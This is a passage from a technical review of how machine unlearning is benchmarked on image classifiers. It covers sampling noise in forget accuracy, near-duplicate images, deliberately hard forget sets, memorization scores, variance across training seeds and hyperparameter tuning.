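A forget accuracy of zero is a serious error when the forget set is a random subset of images, although it matches the retrained model in class-wise forgetting. The retrained CIFAR-10 model of Jia and colleagues labels about 4,730 of the 5,000 forgotten images correctly, so a model that got all of them wrong would behave very differently.

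A model that mislabels every deleted image would also reveal which images its owner had deleted. If it still labels 94.4% of new images correctly, it mislabels only 5.6% of them, so a wrong label is about 18 times as likely for a deleted image as for a new one. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues therefore count a forget accuracy below the retrained model's as over-forgetting, and one above it as insufficient forgetting.

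Because forget and test accuracy should be nearly equal, some researchers use test accuracy as the target. Li and colleagues report the absolute difference between an unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and on the test set. This needs no retrained model, which is useful when retraining takes too much compute. But the difference can also be small because the model does badly on both sets, so they also subtract the difference from test accuracy to get a combined score.

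The retrained models in the table have differences of 0.07 to 0.57 points, so exactly zero is not the right target either. The best difference that Li and colleagues report for ResNet-18 is 0.17 points, at a test accuracy of 82%. With 5,000 forgotten images and 10,000 test images, one run at that accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so 0.17 is indistinguishable from zero or from one point.

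### Sampling noise

A model's unlearning accuracy (UA) depends partly on which images the draw happened to pick. If a model mislabels a share *p* of unseen images, its UA on a random sample of *n* images has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 5.5%, about the value for a retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard error is 1.02 percentage points with 500 images and 0.32 with 5,000.

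Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the spread directly in *Challenging Forgets* by retraining a ResNet-18 for ten random forget sets at each of four sizes. The table compares their results with the formula. Its last two columns give the smallest difference in UA between two methods that would be statistically significant at the 95% level if each method had its own random draws and there were no other noise. All values except the number of images are in percentage points.

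| Images forgotten | Standard error from the formula | UA of retrained models, mean ± standard deviation | Clear difference, one draw each | Clear difference, ten draws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 1.02 | 5.85 ± 0.69 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 0.46 | 5.92 ± 0.44 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.32 | 5.28 ± 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 0.23 | 5.76 ± 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At 2,500 images or more, the formula accounts for almost all of the measured spread. At 500 images, the measured spread is lower than the formula predicts, but a standard deviation estimated from ten draws is accurate only to within about 25%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

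These thresholds are large compared with the effect that the benchmark measures. The original model labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so its UA is close to zero, only about 5.5 points below that of the retrained model. With a single draw of 500 images, two methods would have to differ by half of that gap before the result meant much. With ten draws of 5,000 images, a half-point difference is clear, but the second decimal place in a results table is noise.

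Testing both methods on the same forget set makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set then raises the UA of both, and the noise comes only from images that one method classifies correctly and the other misclassifies. If two methods have similar UA and disagree on 2% of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 points, compared with about 0.46 for separate draws. Researchers need to record the difference for each draw to benefit from this, because it can't be recovered from each method's mean and standard deviation.

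The formula gives the minimum variation, since unlearning methods add their own. Fan and colleagues found a standard deviation of almost 20 points for SCRUB's UA at 10%, about sixty times the variation from the draw alone. Test accuracy also varied by 18 points, so SCRUB probably damaged the whole network in some trials.

A reported spread can also be suspiciously small. Jia and colleagues give the UA of their retrained CIFAR-10 model as 5.41 ± 0.11 over ten trials. If each trial used a new forget set of 5,000 images, a spread that low would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The low spread would be easier to explain if the trials varied the training but reused the same forget set. Their SVHN row has the same ± values as the CIFAR-10 row in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the SVHN spread is not reliable.

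This affects how to read the SVHN result, where forget accuracy was 0.43 points below test accuracy. If there were ten separate draws from the standard training set, the gap is about three standard errors, and the known mismatch between SVHN's training and test sets is a plausible cause. If there was one shared draw, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could explain.

### Images with a near-duplicate in the retain set

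The comparison with a retrained model assumes that removing an image from the training set removes what the network could learn from it. This assumption fails when the training set also contains a near-duplicate of the image. In a 10% random draw, the near-duplicate of a forgotten image stays in the retain set nine times out of ten. The retrained model then trains on the near-duplicate and labels the forgotten image correctly, much as the original model did. Class-wise forgetting mostly avoids this problem because near-duplicates usually have the same label and are removed together.

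Duplicates between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets show how strong the effect is. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set. A ResNet with 110 layers had an error rate of 0% on these images and 5.3% on the full test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts any test image that shows the same object in the same pose as a training image, and finds about 800. Most classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate on them.

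Duplicates within the training set matter most for unlearning, but Barz and Denzler did not look for them. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using the program imagededup with a similarity threshold of 0.85 (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023).

A random forget set of 5,000 images would include about 530 of those duplicates, and roughly 475 of them would still have a match in the retain set. If the retrained model classifies nearly all of these correctly, its UA is about half a point lower than it would be without duplicates. The comparison with other methods is still fair, because they are tested on the same images. But almost a tenth of the forget set is then of little use for judging whether a method worked, since even full retraining barely changes the predictions on those images.

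The count depends heavily on the definition of a duplicate. In *CE-Dedup*, Li, Chang and Liu (2021) reduced each image to a 64-bit code and treated two images as duplicates if their codes differed by at most a set number of bits. They tried several ways of computing the code, including PHash, which uses the image's coarse frequency pattern, and DHash, which compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

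| Method and allowed difference | Removed from CIFAR-10 training set | Removed from SVHN training set |
|---|---|---|
| PHash, 6 bits | 525 | about 1,000 |
| DHash, 6 bits | 500 | about 16,400 |
| PHash, 10 bits | 2,639 | about 13,700 |
| PHash, 12 bits | 8,767 | about 31,000 |

For SVHN, two methods with the same allowance give counts that differ by a factor of sixteen. Small images of the same digit can look alike without coming from the same house number, so the higher counts probably include many false matches. No single figure for SVHN is trustworthy without a visual inspection like the one Barz and Denzler did for CIFAR.

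With twins, methods that force a wrong answer on the forgotten copy are also likely to make the network mislabel the retained copy. Average retain accuracy can hide this damage because it covers tens of thousands of unaffected images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues therefore find the closest retained image of the same class for each forgotten image and measure accuracy on these neighbours separately. Their 5,000 forgotten images had 4,575 different neighbours.

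Researchers could avoid leaving copies of forgotten images in the retained data by removing duplicates before drawing the forget set, or by always forgetting every copy of an image together. Either way, they would need to publish their rule for identifying copies, because the number of affected images can range from hundreds to thousands depending on the rule.

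## Forget sets chosen to be hard

A random forget set consists mostly of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the original and retrained models predict different labels for only about one in twenty images in such a set, and the rest are little help in judging whether a method forgets enough.

In 2024, two groups selected forget sets deliberately. Fan and colleagues searched for the images whose influence is hardest to remove. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, sorted images by how strongly the network had memorised them. Both groups call their forget sets hard, but the sets contain nearly opposite kinds of image.

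### Searching for the worst case

Fan and colleagues treat the choice of forget set as a two-level optimisation problem. Each training image *i* has a selection value *w*ᵢ, which is 1 if the image is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't. The values add up to *m*, the number of images to forget. The ordinary training loss of a network with weights θ on image *i* is *L*ᵢ(θ).

The lower level unlearns the selected images by finding the θ that minimises

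Σ [(1 − *w*ᵢ) × *L*ᵢ(θ) − *w*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ(θ)]

This pushes the loss down on retained images and up on forgotten ones. Call the resulting weights θᵤ. The upper level chooses the selection values that minimise

Σ *w*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ(θᵤ) + γ × Σ *w*ᵢ²

The first sum is the unlearned model's loss on the images it should have forgotten. Minimising it selects images that the model still classifies correctly after unlearning. The second sum, with γ = 0.0001, stabilises the calculation.

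The upper level is expensive to solve because any change in the selection also changes θᵤ. An exact slope would require differentiating through the whole unlearning run. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each slope in the lower level:

new θ = old θ − β × sign(slope of the lower-level loss)

Every network weight thus moves up or down by the same fixed step β. A tiny change in *w*ᵢ almost never flips a sign, so it almost never changes θᵤ, and the indirect part of the slope is zero. What remains for image *i* is simply

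*L*ᵢ(θᵤ) + 2γ*w*ᵢ

The search alternates between the two levels. It unlearns the current selection for ten epochs, then lowers each image's selection value roughly in proportion to the loss on that image. For this step the values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a correction keeps their sum at *m*. After about 20 rounds, the *m* images with the largest values become the forget set.

The sign trick does not account for how larger changes in the selection alter the unlearned model, so the search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible set. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, because the retrained model's unlearning accuracy (UA) was 0.00, the lowest possible score, for sets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data. The model labelled every deleted image correctly without having trained on any of them.

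The membership inference attack (MIA) results followed the same pattern. The MIA score here is the percentage of forgotten images that the attack classifies as new to the model. Retrained models scored 13% to 14% on random sets and at most 0.03% on the worst-case sets, where the attack misclassified nearly every forgotten image as training data.

### What the search selects

The selected images appear redundant. Fan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with worst-case sets of various sizes removed. The networks were about as accurate as ones trained on subsets picked by EL2N and GraNd, two established methods for finding the most useful training images. With 20% of the data removed, a retrained model scored 94.60% on test images if the removed images were the worst-case set and 94.04% if they were random. On CIFAR-100, removing the worst-case 5% or 10% gave higher accuracy than training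 on the full dataset.

The search could enlarge the forget set to 34% of CIFAR-10's training data, about 17,000 images, before the retrained model made any errors on it. Any part of that set also works as a worst-case set, so there is no unique worst set of 5,000 images.

The chosen forget sets also carry over between networks. When Fan and colleagues searched for a set with one of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 or VGG-19) and retrained another, UA stayed far below its value for random sets. The contrast is larger on other datasets because networks make more errors on their unseen images. For 10% forget sets, the retrained model's UA fell from 25.06 with random sets to 0.13 with chosen sets on CIFAR-100, and from 36.40 to 0.78 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

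The same search can select whole classes. On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues chose a tenth of the classes and deleted 90% of the images in each. The retrained model's UA was 72.92 for random classes and 45.92 for worst-case classes. Many of the worst-case classes were animals and insects.

### Methods on the worst-case set

The table shows Fan and colleagues' results, in percentages, for a worst-case forget set of 10% of CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and ten trials. The average gap is the mean absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models across UA, MIA, retain accuracy and test accuracy, so lower is better. Boundary expanding and boundary shrinking are also relabelling methods.

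| Model | UA | MIA | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94.66 | 0.00 |
| CF-k | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94.34 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 0.01 | 0.04 | 92.78 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning (FT) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 91.58 | 1.37 |
| l1-sparse | 0.02 | 0.11 | 90.96 | 1.72 |
| EU-k | 0.68 | 5.02 | 90.08 | 3.28 |
| SalUn | 0.96 | 96.43 | 94.03 | 24.51 |
| Random relabelling (RL) | 1.93 | 96.70 | 93.83 | 24.88 |
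| Boundary expanding | 19.47 | 81.45 | 75.41 | 34.70 |
| Boundary shrinking | 29.75 | 74.88 | 72.07 | 37.22 |

CF-k comes first because it barely changes the model. In this experiment it trained only the last layer, and its UA was just 0.02 even on random forget sets. When the original and retrained models already make the same prediction on every forgotten image, a method that barely changes the original stays close to the retrained model on those images.

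SalUn, by contrast, is far from the retrained model here, although it had the smallest average gap of the nine methods on random sets (1.89). It still labels 99% of the forgotten images correctly, but the attack classifies 96% of them as images outside the training set. Training on wrong labels probably lowers the network's confidence even when its top answer is still right. Unusually low confidence on a very ordinary photograph could reveal that the photograph was deleted, although the 96% would look like almost perfect forgetting to someone who read the MIA column without the Retrain row.

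The choice of lower level in the search does not explain the result. The original lower level uses no relabelling, which could have favoured methods that resemble it, so Fan and colleagues repeated the search with RL in the lower level. On the new set, RL's MIA score was 98.36 and SalUn's was 97.40, against 0.16 for the retrained model.

### Sorting images by memorization

Zhao and colleagues start from a memorization score that Vitaly Feldman introduced. For image *i*, it is

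P(a model trained on all the data labels *i* correctly) − P(a model trained on all the data except *i* labels *i* correctly)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs with different random seeds. A typical picture of a frog scores close to 0, because networks recognise it whether or not they trained on it. A picture of a frog labelled "truck" scores close to 1, because a network can give that label only if it has memorised the picture.

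Zhao and colleagues computed the score for 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose three sets of 3,000: a low set with the lowest scores, a medium set with the scores closest to 0.5, and a high set with the highest scores. For each set, they retrained a ResNet-18 without those images and then tested it on them. Accuracy was 99.7% on the low set, 73.6% on the medium set and 23.4% on the high set. The medium figure is well above the roughly 50% expected from a score of 0.5, perhaps because too few images have scores near 0.5 to fill the set.

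The tug-of-war score (ToW) compares unlearning methods by how closely their accuracy matches the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. It subtracts each of the three accuracy differences from one and multiplies the results, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Model | ToW, low | ToW, medium | ToW, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (no unlearning) | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
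| Influence unlearning (IU) | 0.986 | 0.738 | 0.381 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| Gradient ascent (GA) | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| FT | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| l1-sparse | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| RL | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Most methods do worse as memorization rises, and the two relabelling methods do best on the high-memorization set. SalUn labels 81.3% of the low-memorization set correctly, far below the retrained model's 99.7%. On the high-memorization set, it labels 32.3% correctly, fairly close to the retrained model's 23.4%, while GA labels 85.1% correctly.

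Small differences in the table are unreliable, because most rows average only three runs (six for relabelling) and the 95% confidence intervals on the high set are mostly between ±0.06 and ±0.10. The networks are also weak for CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of about 84%. The reversal for relabelling did not appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn fell from 0.964 on the low set to 0.538 on the high set and RL fell from 0.770 to 0.409. The original model's decline recurred there, from 0.983 to 0.026.

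*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also tested methods at several memorization levels and reports that each method's effectiveness varied with the level. Like Zhao and colleagues, it reports that memorized images are harder to unlearn.

### Two meanings of "hard"

The images that Fan and colleagues call the worst case behave like the low-memorization set, which Zhao and colleagues call easy, although neither group compared its images with the other's. Retrained models label nearly all the images in both sets correctly, and unlearning methods also give similar results on both. On the low-memorization set, the attack classified 96.0% of the images as new after SalUn and 1.0% after retraining, almost the same figures as on the worst-case set.

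The groups disagree because they define difficulty differently. Fan and colleagues ask how hard it is to make a model misclassify the forgotten images. This is very hard for redundant images, which even a retrained model still classifies correctly. Zhao and colleagues ask how far an unlearned model ends up from a retrained one. Redundant images are easy by this definition, because the original model is already very close to the retrained one.

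Fan and colleagues' data support this explanation. They reversed the upper-level objective to find the images that unlearning most easily makes the model mislabel, which they called the easiest case. The retrained model mislabelled 43.18% of them. The table shows the results for 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Model | UA, "easiest" set | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 43.18 | 0.00 |
| FT | 28.86 | 9.10 |
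| l1-sparse | 26.26 | 10.48 |
| RL | 22.84 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 16.76 | 11.94 |
| EU-k | 9.48 | 21.90 |
| CF-k | 0.10 | 27.24 |

On the "easiest" set, every method in the table forgets too little and is further from the retrained model than it was on random sets. CF-k has the largest average gap here, 27.24, compared with an almost perfect 0.08 on the "worst-case" set. By the usual standard of closeness to retraining, the "easiest" set is harder than the "worst-case" set for methods that forget too little, and easier for methods that forget too much.

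A benchmark therefore needs both redundant and memorised images. A method can score well on redundant images alone by leaving the model unchanged, and on memorised images alone by damaging the model's answers on any forgotten image.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that memorisation makes unlearning easier. Its experiment trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with varying amounts of random noise, where more noise forced more memorisation, and then tried to unlearn 10% of the training set. Loss on the forget set rose faster in the networks that had memorised more. The speed of that rise measures how quickly a model can be pushed into errors, much like the criterion of Fan and colleagues, so the result does not conflict with the finding that memorised images leave more to undo.

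### Unlearning one level at a time

Because different methods suit different images, Zhao and colleagues proposed the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM). It splits the forget set into groups of images with similar memorization scores and unlearns the groups one after another, with a choice of method for each. At each step, it treats the later groups as retained data.

They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each memorization level. To check whether any gain came from the sorting, they also split the same images into three random groups. The table gives ToW when a single method is applied to all three groups.

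| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Low, then medium, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| l1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Random groups lowered the score for every method, so working in steps does not help by itself. The best result, 0.965, came from applying no method to the low group, FT to the medium group and SalUn to the high group.

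Part of SalUn's gain comes from later steps, which include training on retained images, raising accuracy on the low group after the first step lowers it too much. The order can also matter, since running SalUn from high to low gave nearly the same ToW (0.881), but the difference from the retrained model's MIA score grew from 3.1 to 22.1 percentage points.

These gains are probably larger than a user would see. A third of this forget set is highly memorised, whereas most images in a typical deletion request would not be. Zhao and colleagues also chose the method for each group using their earlier results on the same dataset. After every step, they adjusted the settings to match the accuracy of a retrained model, but a user who had that model would not need to unlearn. For NegGrad+, the confidence intervals with and without RUM overlap.

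### Forgotten images with close neighbours

Zhao and colleagues studied a second possible source of difficulty, which they call entanglement: the degree to which forgotten and retained images mix in the network's internal representation. They take each image's representation from just before the final layer and compute

entanglement score = (*V*(retain) + *V*(forget)) / [½ × (*d*(retain)² + *d*(forget)²)]

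*V* is a set's average squared distance from its own mean, and *d* is the distance from that mean to the mean of all training images. The score is high when the two sets are spread out and their means are very close together.

To vary the entanglement score, Zhao and colleagues sorted images by distance from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant images formed the low-entanglement set, and images progressively closer to the mean formed the medium and high sets. The three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one. FT fell only from 0.952 to 0.908, while RL fell from 0.767 to 0.443.

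The experiment does not isolate entanglement well, because the average memorization score rose along with it, from 0.084 to 0.134 and then 0.390. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set also dropped, from 95.1% to 77.3%. Even the untouched baseline's ToW fell from 0.944 to 0.759, and damage to neighbours cannot explain that drop because the model had not changed.

The range of scores is also narrow. The mean of a random forget set differs from the overall mean only by sampling error, so for 3,000 of 45,000 images the formula gives an entanglement score of about 13,000. Even the "high" set is much less entangled than a random one. The three sets sorted by memorization have entanglement scores between about 14,700 and 32,800, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat memorization and entanglement as separate factors.

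They suggest that relabelling does badly on entangled sets because training on a wrong label for a forgotten image also makes the model misclassify similar retained images. SalUn's results do not fit this explanation, since its retain accuracy was higher on the high-entanglement set (99.97%) than on the low-entanglement one (91.4%). Its ToW fell on the high-entanglement set because it classified only 40.7% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model.

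Overall retain accuracy can hide damage to a few images, so the retain-similar test set of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues contains only the closest same-class neighbours of the forgotten images. For each forgotten image, they pick the retained image of the same class with the highest cosine similarity, calculated from the 512 numbers that the original model computes internally for each image.

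They tested a method that resets up to 30% of the network's weights, chosen for their importance to the forget set, and retrains only those weights on the retained images. They proposed subtracting each weight's importance to the retained images before choosing which weights to reset, so that the method doesn't reset weights important to both sets. Each value below is the retrained model's accuracy minus the unlearned model's, in percentage points.

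| How the method chooses weights | Similar retained images | All retained images | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to forget set only | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2.70 |
| Minus importance to 5,000 retained images | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Minus importance to all retained images | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| Ratio of the two, 5,000 retained images | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.86 |

Subtraction improved the match on all three sets. The ratio version protected the neighbours but forgot too little. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues describe the reduction in damage as consistent, but four of the six further variants that gave extra weight to the forget set did worse on the neighbours than the unmodified method.

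The effect is also tiny. With 4,575 neighbours, a drop of 0.31 points is about 14 images and a drop of 0.04 points is about two, and both results come from a single forget set. The original method damaged the neighbours less than retained images in general, the opposite of the concern that motivated the test. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these neighbours are easy to relearn because they lie among many similar images. The test would be more informative for relabelling methods, which they did not include.

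### What hard sets cost and leave out

Memorization scores take a long time to compute because they require comparing many models trained with and without each image. The timings that Zhao and colleagues give imply that scoring CIFAR-10 took as long as about 950 retrainings, which would be four weeks of computing at the 43 minutes per retraining that Jia and colleagues reported. The search that Fan and colleagues used takes far less computing. Its twenty rounds of ten epochs total 200 epochs, slightly more than the 182 they used for one retraining.

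Zhao and colleagues also tried a substitute for the memorization score that needs less computation. They average the probability that the model gives to an image's correct label over all the epochs of ordinary training, since a network usually learns typical images early. This takes about 17% as much computation as one retraining, and its rank correlation with the memorization score on CIFAR-10 was −0.80. Sorting by this average raised FT's ToW from 0.731 to 0.927 and SCRUB's from 0.802 to 0.945. However, it lowered SalUn's from 0.859 to 0.737, so it is a less dependable guide than the memorization score.

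Researchers can reuse published scores, but the scores depend on the network. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) used published scores for CIFAR-100 and computed its own for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. It also computed scores for two transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) lists several other signs of difficulty proposed in earlier work on image classifiers, including an image's distance from the boundary between classes and the number of unlearning steps it needs. According to the paper, researchers can observe these only after running an unlearning method, which is too late to choose a method or plan a benchmark. The memorization score can be computed before unlearning, but it requires all the extra training.

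Neither 2024 study tested SVHN, whose hard sets might look quite different from those of CIFAR-10. SVHN's many similar-looking digits could supply redundant images, and its unclear or wrongly labelled ones could supply memorised images. Both studies also select images purely by how models behave on them. Real requests to delete photographs do not follow this rule, and one person's photographs may closely resemble each other. Sets built from extremes show how a method can fail, but not how often it would fail on real requests.

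## Training the original and retrained models and tuning the methods

Two networks trained on the same images still differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the images at random. A benchmark could therefore use any of a huge number of retrained models as its standard. The formal definition of unlearning uses the distribution of all these models.

### The formal definition

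Zhao and colleagues use a definition modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits what a computation can reveal about any one record. An unlearning method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner for a given training algorithm, training set and forget set if, for every set *B* of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *B*) + δ

and the inequality also holds with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. The probabilities are over the random choices in training and unlearning. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

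*B* can stand for any property of a model, such as labelling a particular frog image correctly. If 80% of retrained models label it correctly, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between 77% and 83% of unlearned models must do so too. The same kind of limit applies to every other property, including ones that no benchmark measures. The values of ε and δ are unknown for most approximate methods.

Comparisons between the spread of unlearned models and the spread of retrained models have to include the randomness in training the original model. Some unlearning methods involve no randomness, so they always produce the same unlearned model from a given original model. That single model can't match the spread of retrained models, however good the method is.

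A small distance between the weights of an unlearned model and one retrained model is also poor evidence. Hayes and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for example if one has the same internal units in a different order. Andreou and colleagues measured this distance for models trained on face photographs, after applying six methods meant to make a model forget one person. For ResNet-18, all six distances lay between 31.5 and 32.3. Fine-tuning (FT) gave the smallest distance, although the model still recognised that person in 29% of test images. Random relabelling (RL) gave a larger distance, even though the model's forget accuracy was zero, like the retrained model's.

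### Variation between original models

Researchers often train one original model and run each unlearning method on it several times with different random seeds. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) show how this can mislead. They trained 75 original models on each of two datasets, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20 (the same images in 20 broader classes), and ran every method ten times on each model.

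They divide the variance of a score into σ²(train), the part due to differences between original models, and σ²(unlearn), the part due to randomness in the unlearning itself. With *I* original models and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

[σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn) / *J*] / *I*

Repeating unlearning on the same original model averages out the variation between unlearning runs but not the variation between original models. For UNSIR, a method that first impairs the network and then repairs it, the average variance of forget accuracy in class-wise forgetting was 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. With these variances, ten unlearning runs on one original model would give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten original models.

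The table shows how much the methods differ. Its last column gives the number of original models needed for a 95% confidence interval two points wide. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an incompetent "teacher" on the forgotten images. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set.

| Method | σ²(train) | σ²(unlearn) | Original models needed |
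|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 12 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 184 |
| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0.0 | 1,749 |

These are averages over ten forget sets, and the values for single classes vary widely. The corrected form of SSD has no random steps, so ten runs on one original model would give identical scores and a reported spread of zero. Retrained models usually varied less than models unlearned from different original models, so relying on a single original model is typically a larger problem than relying on a single retrained model.

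Training takes much longer than unlearning, so a few unlearning runs per original model can still be worthwhile. For a fixed amount of computing time, the best number is about

*J* = √[(σ²(unlearn) / σ²(train)) × (training time / time to unlearn and measure)]

For UNSIR this came to about three.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient ascent (GA) in linear regression to show one reason why the original model can matter so much. With a single weight θ and the loss (θ − *y*)², each step of size η multiplies the distance between θ and *y* by 1 + 2η. The difference between two models that start with different weights grows by the same factor, so with η = 0.05, twenty steps make it 6.7 times as large.

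Yu and colleagues mainly studied models trained in several stages. They trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning to each. The resulting loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20 points between orders. A CIFAR-10 classifier normally trains in one stage on shuffled images, so stage order doesn't matter, but differences between seeds could grow in a similar way.

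### Training recipes

Researchers also choose a network, the number of epochs, how many images to hold back for validation, and whether to use data augmentation, which shows the network randomly shifted, mirrored or rotated copies of each image. Fan and colleagues trained for 182 epochs on CIFAR-10 and Hayes and colleagues for just over 80, while Lanyon and colleagues list a schedule of 20. The resulting models have little in common beyond the name of the dataset:

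| Source and model | Network | Training images | Accuracy on retained images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, retrained without one class | ResNet-18 | 45,000 | 100.00% | 94.83% |
| Hayes and colleagues, original | ResNet-18 | 25,000 | – | 73% |
| Fu and colleagues, retrained | ResNet-18 | about 25,000 | 98.41% | 71.68% |
| Becker and Liebig, original | Five fully connected layers | 1,000 | 55% | 26% |

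The third row comes from *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026). The size of its training set is inferred from the attack data, in which 500 images are 2% of the training set. The last row comes from *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (Becker and Liebig, 2022), which used 100 greyscale images per class to save time and memory.

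Hayes and colleagues attribute their low test accuracy to the halved training set and the lack of augmentation. They left augmentation out to match earlier unlearning studies. Without it, the network trains on identical images in every epoch, so it memorises them more easily and generalises less well. Andreou and colleagues' software uses augmentation in training but not in unlearning, so the unlearning methods use slightly different images from the ones the original model trained on.

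Holding back validation images lowers accuracy a little, because fewer images remain for training. But without a validation set, researchers may use the test images to choose settings. In their SCRUB experiments, Hayes and colleagues used held-out images from the test set to decide when to stop.

Even the batch size can determine whether a method works. Becker and Liebig tested Amnesiac Unlearning, which records the weight update from every training batch and later subtracts the updates from batches that contained a forgotten image. They used batches of 64 and in one test removed 100 of their 1,000 images. Only about one batch in a thousand would contain none of those 100 images, so the method undid almost all of the training. Accuracy on the retained images fell to 11%, about the same as guessing.

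The original and retrained models can share a random seed or have separate ones. Becker and Liebig retrained from the same initial weights, and Andreou and colleagues used one seed for both models in their demonstration. Sharing a seed removes one source of difference within each pair, which can make comparisons more precise. The formal definition of unlearning doesn't require it, because the definition concerns distributions rather than matched pairs. Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't guarantee an identical network. Lanyon and colleagues fixed the seeds of all their random number generators, but some of their GPU operations can still give slightly different results each time.

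### Original models with little to forget

An underfitted model has stopped training before learning much about individual images. Suppose an original model labels 60.5% of its training images and 60% of new images correctly. A retrained model would get about 60% of the forgotten images right, half a point less than the original. With 5,000 forgotten images, that gap is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.7 points. The original model would therefore score almost perfectly without any unlearning, and so would any method that barely changed it. Most training images would resemble the low-memorization images of Zhao and colleagues, which leave an unlearning method almost nothing to do.

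Fu and colleagues offer some evidence from an attack that classifies images as forgotten, retained or never seen. They compared CIFAR-10 models with small and large gaps between training and test accuracy. When the gap was small both before and after unlearning, the attack classified 37.5% of images correctly, slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. When both gaps were large, it classified 53.4% correctly.

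A model with low accuracy on its training images can still have memorised some of them. Becker and Liebig's original models reached only 55% accuracy on their retained images, but that was 29 points above their test accuracy, so they had memorised a good deal. However, the models already misclassified the other 45%, and forget accuracy can't register any further loss on such images.

A more serious problem is that many of their retraining runs probably failed. The models retrained without 50 of the 100 ships labelled 57% of the retained images correctly, averaged over 20 starts, but those retrained without any ships labelled only 24% correctly. Removing 50 more images from 950 is unlikely to cause such a large drop. Unlearning methods are usually judged by how closely they match the retrained model, so a method that removed the ships and left everything else intact would be 31 points off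 in accuracy on the retained images, while one that badly damaged the network could come closer.

### Tuning against the retrained model

Jia and colleagues warn that the results of approximate methods can depend heavily on their settings, and that Fisher forgetting (FF) needs careful tuning for each combination of dataset and network. Researchers commonly try many settings and keep those that bring the unlearned model closest to the retrained one. Fu and colleagues still tuned this way in 2026. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 in percent. The first column, which they label "unlearning accuracy", shows plain forget accuracy.

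| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 72.20 | 98.41 | 71.68 |
| SCRUB | 74.80 | 94.41 | 71.16 |
| GA | 74.20 | 94.37 | 69.08 |
| Sparsity (weight pruning) | 60.20 | 96.09 | 58.35 |
| SISA | 64.42 | 84.72 | 64.97 |

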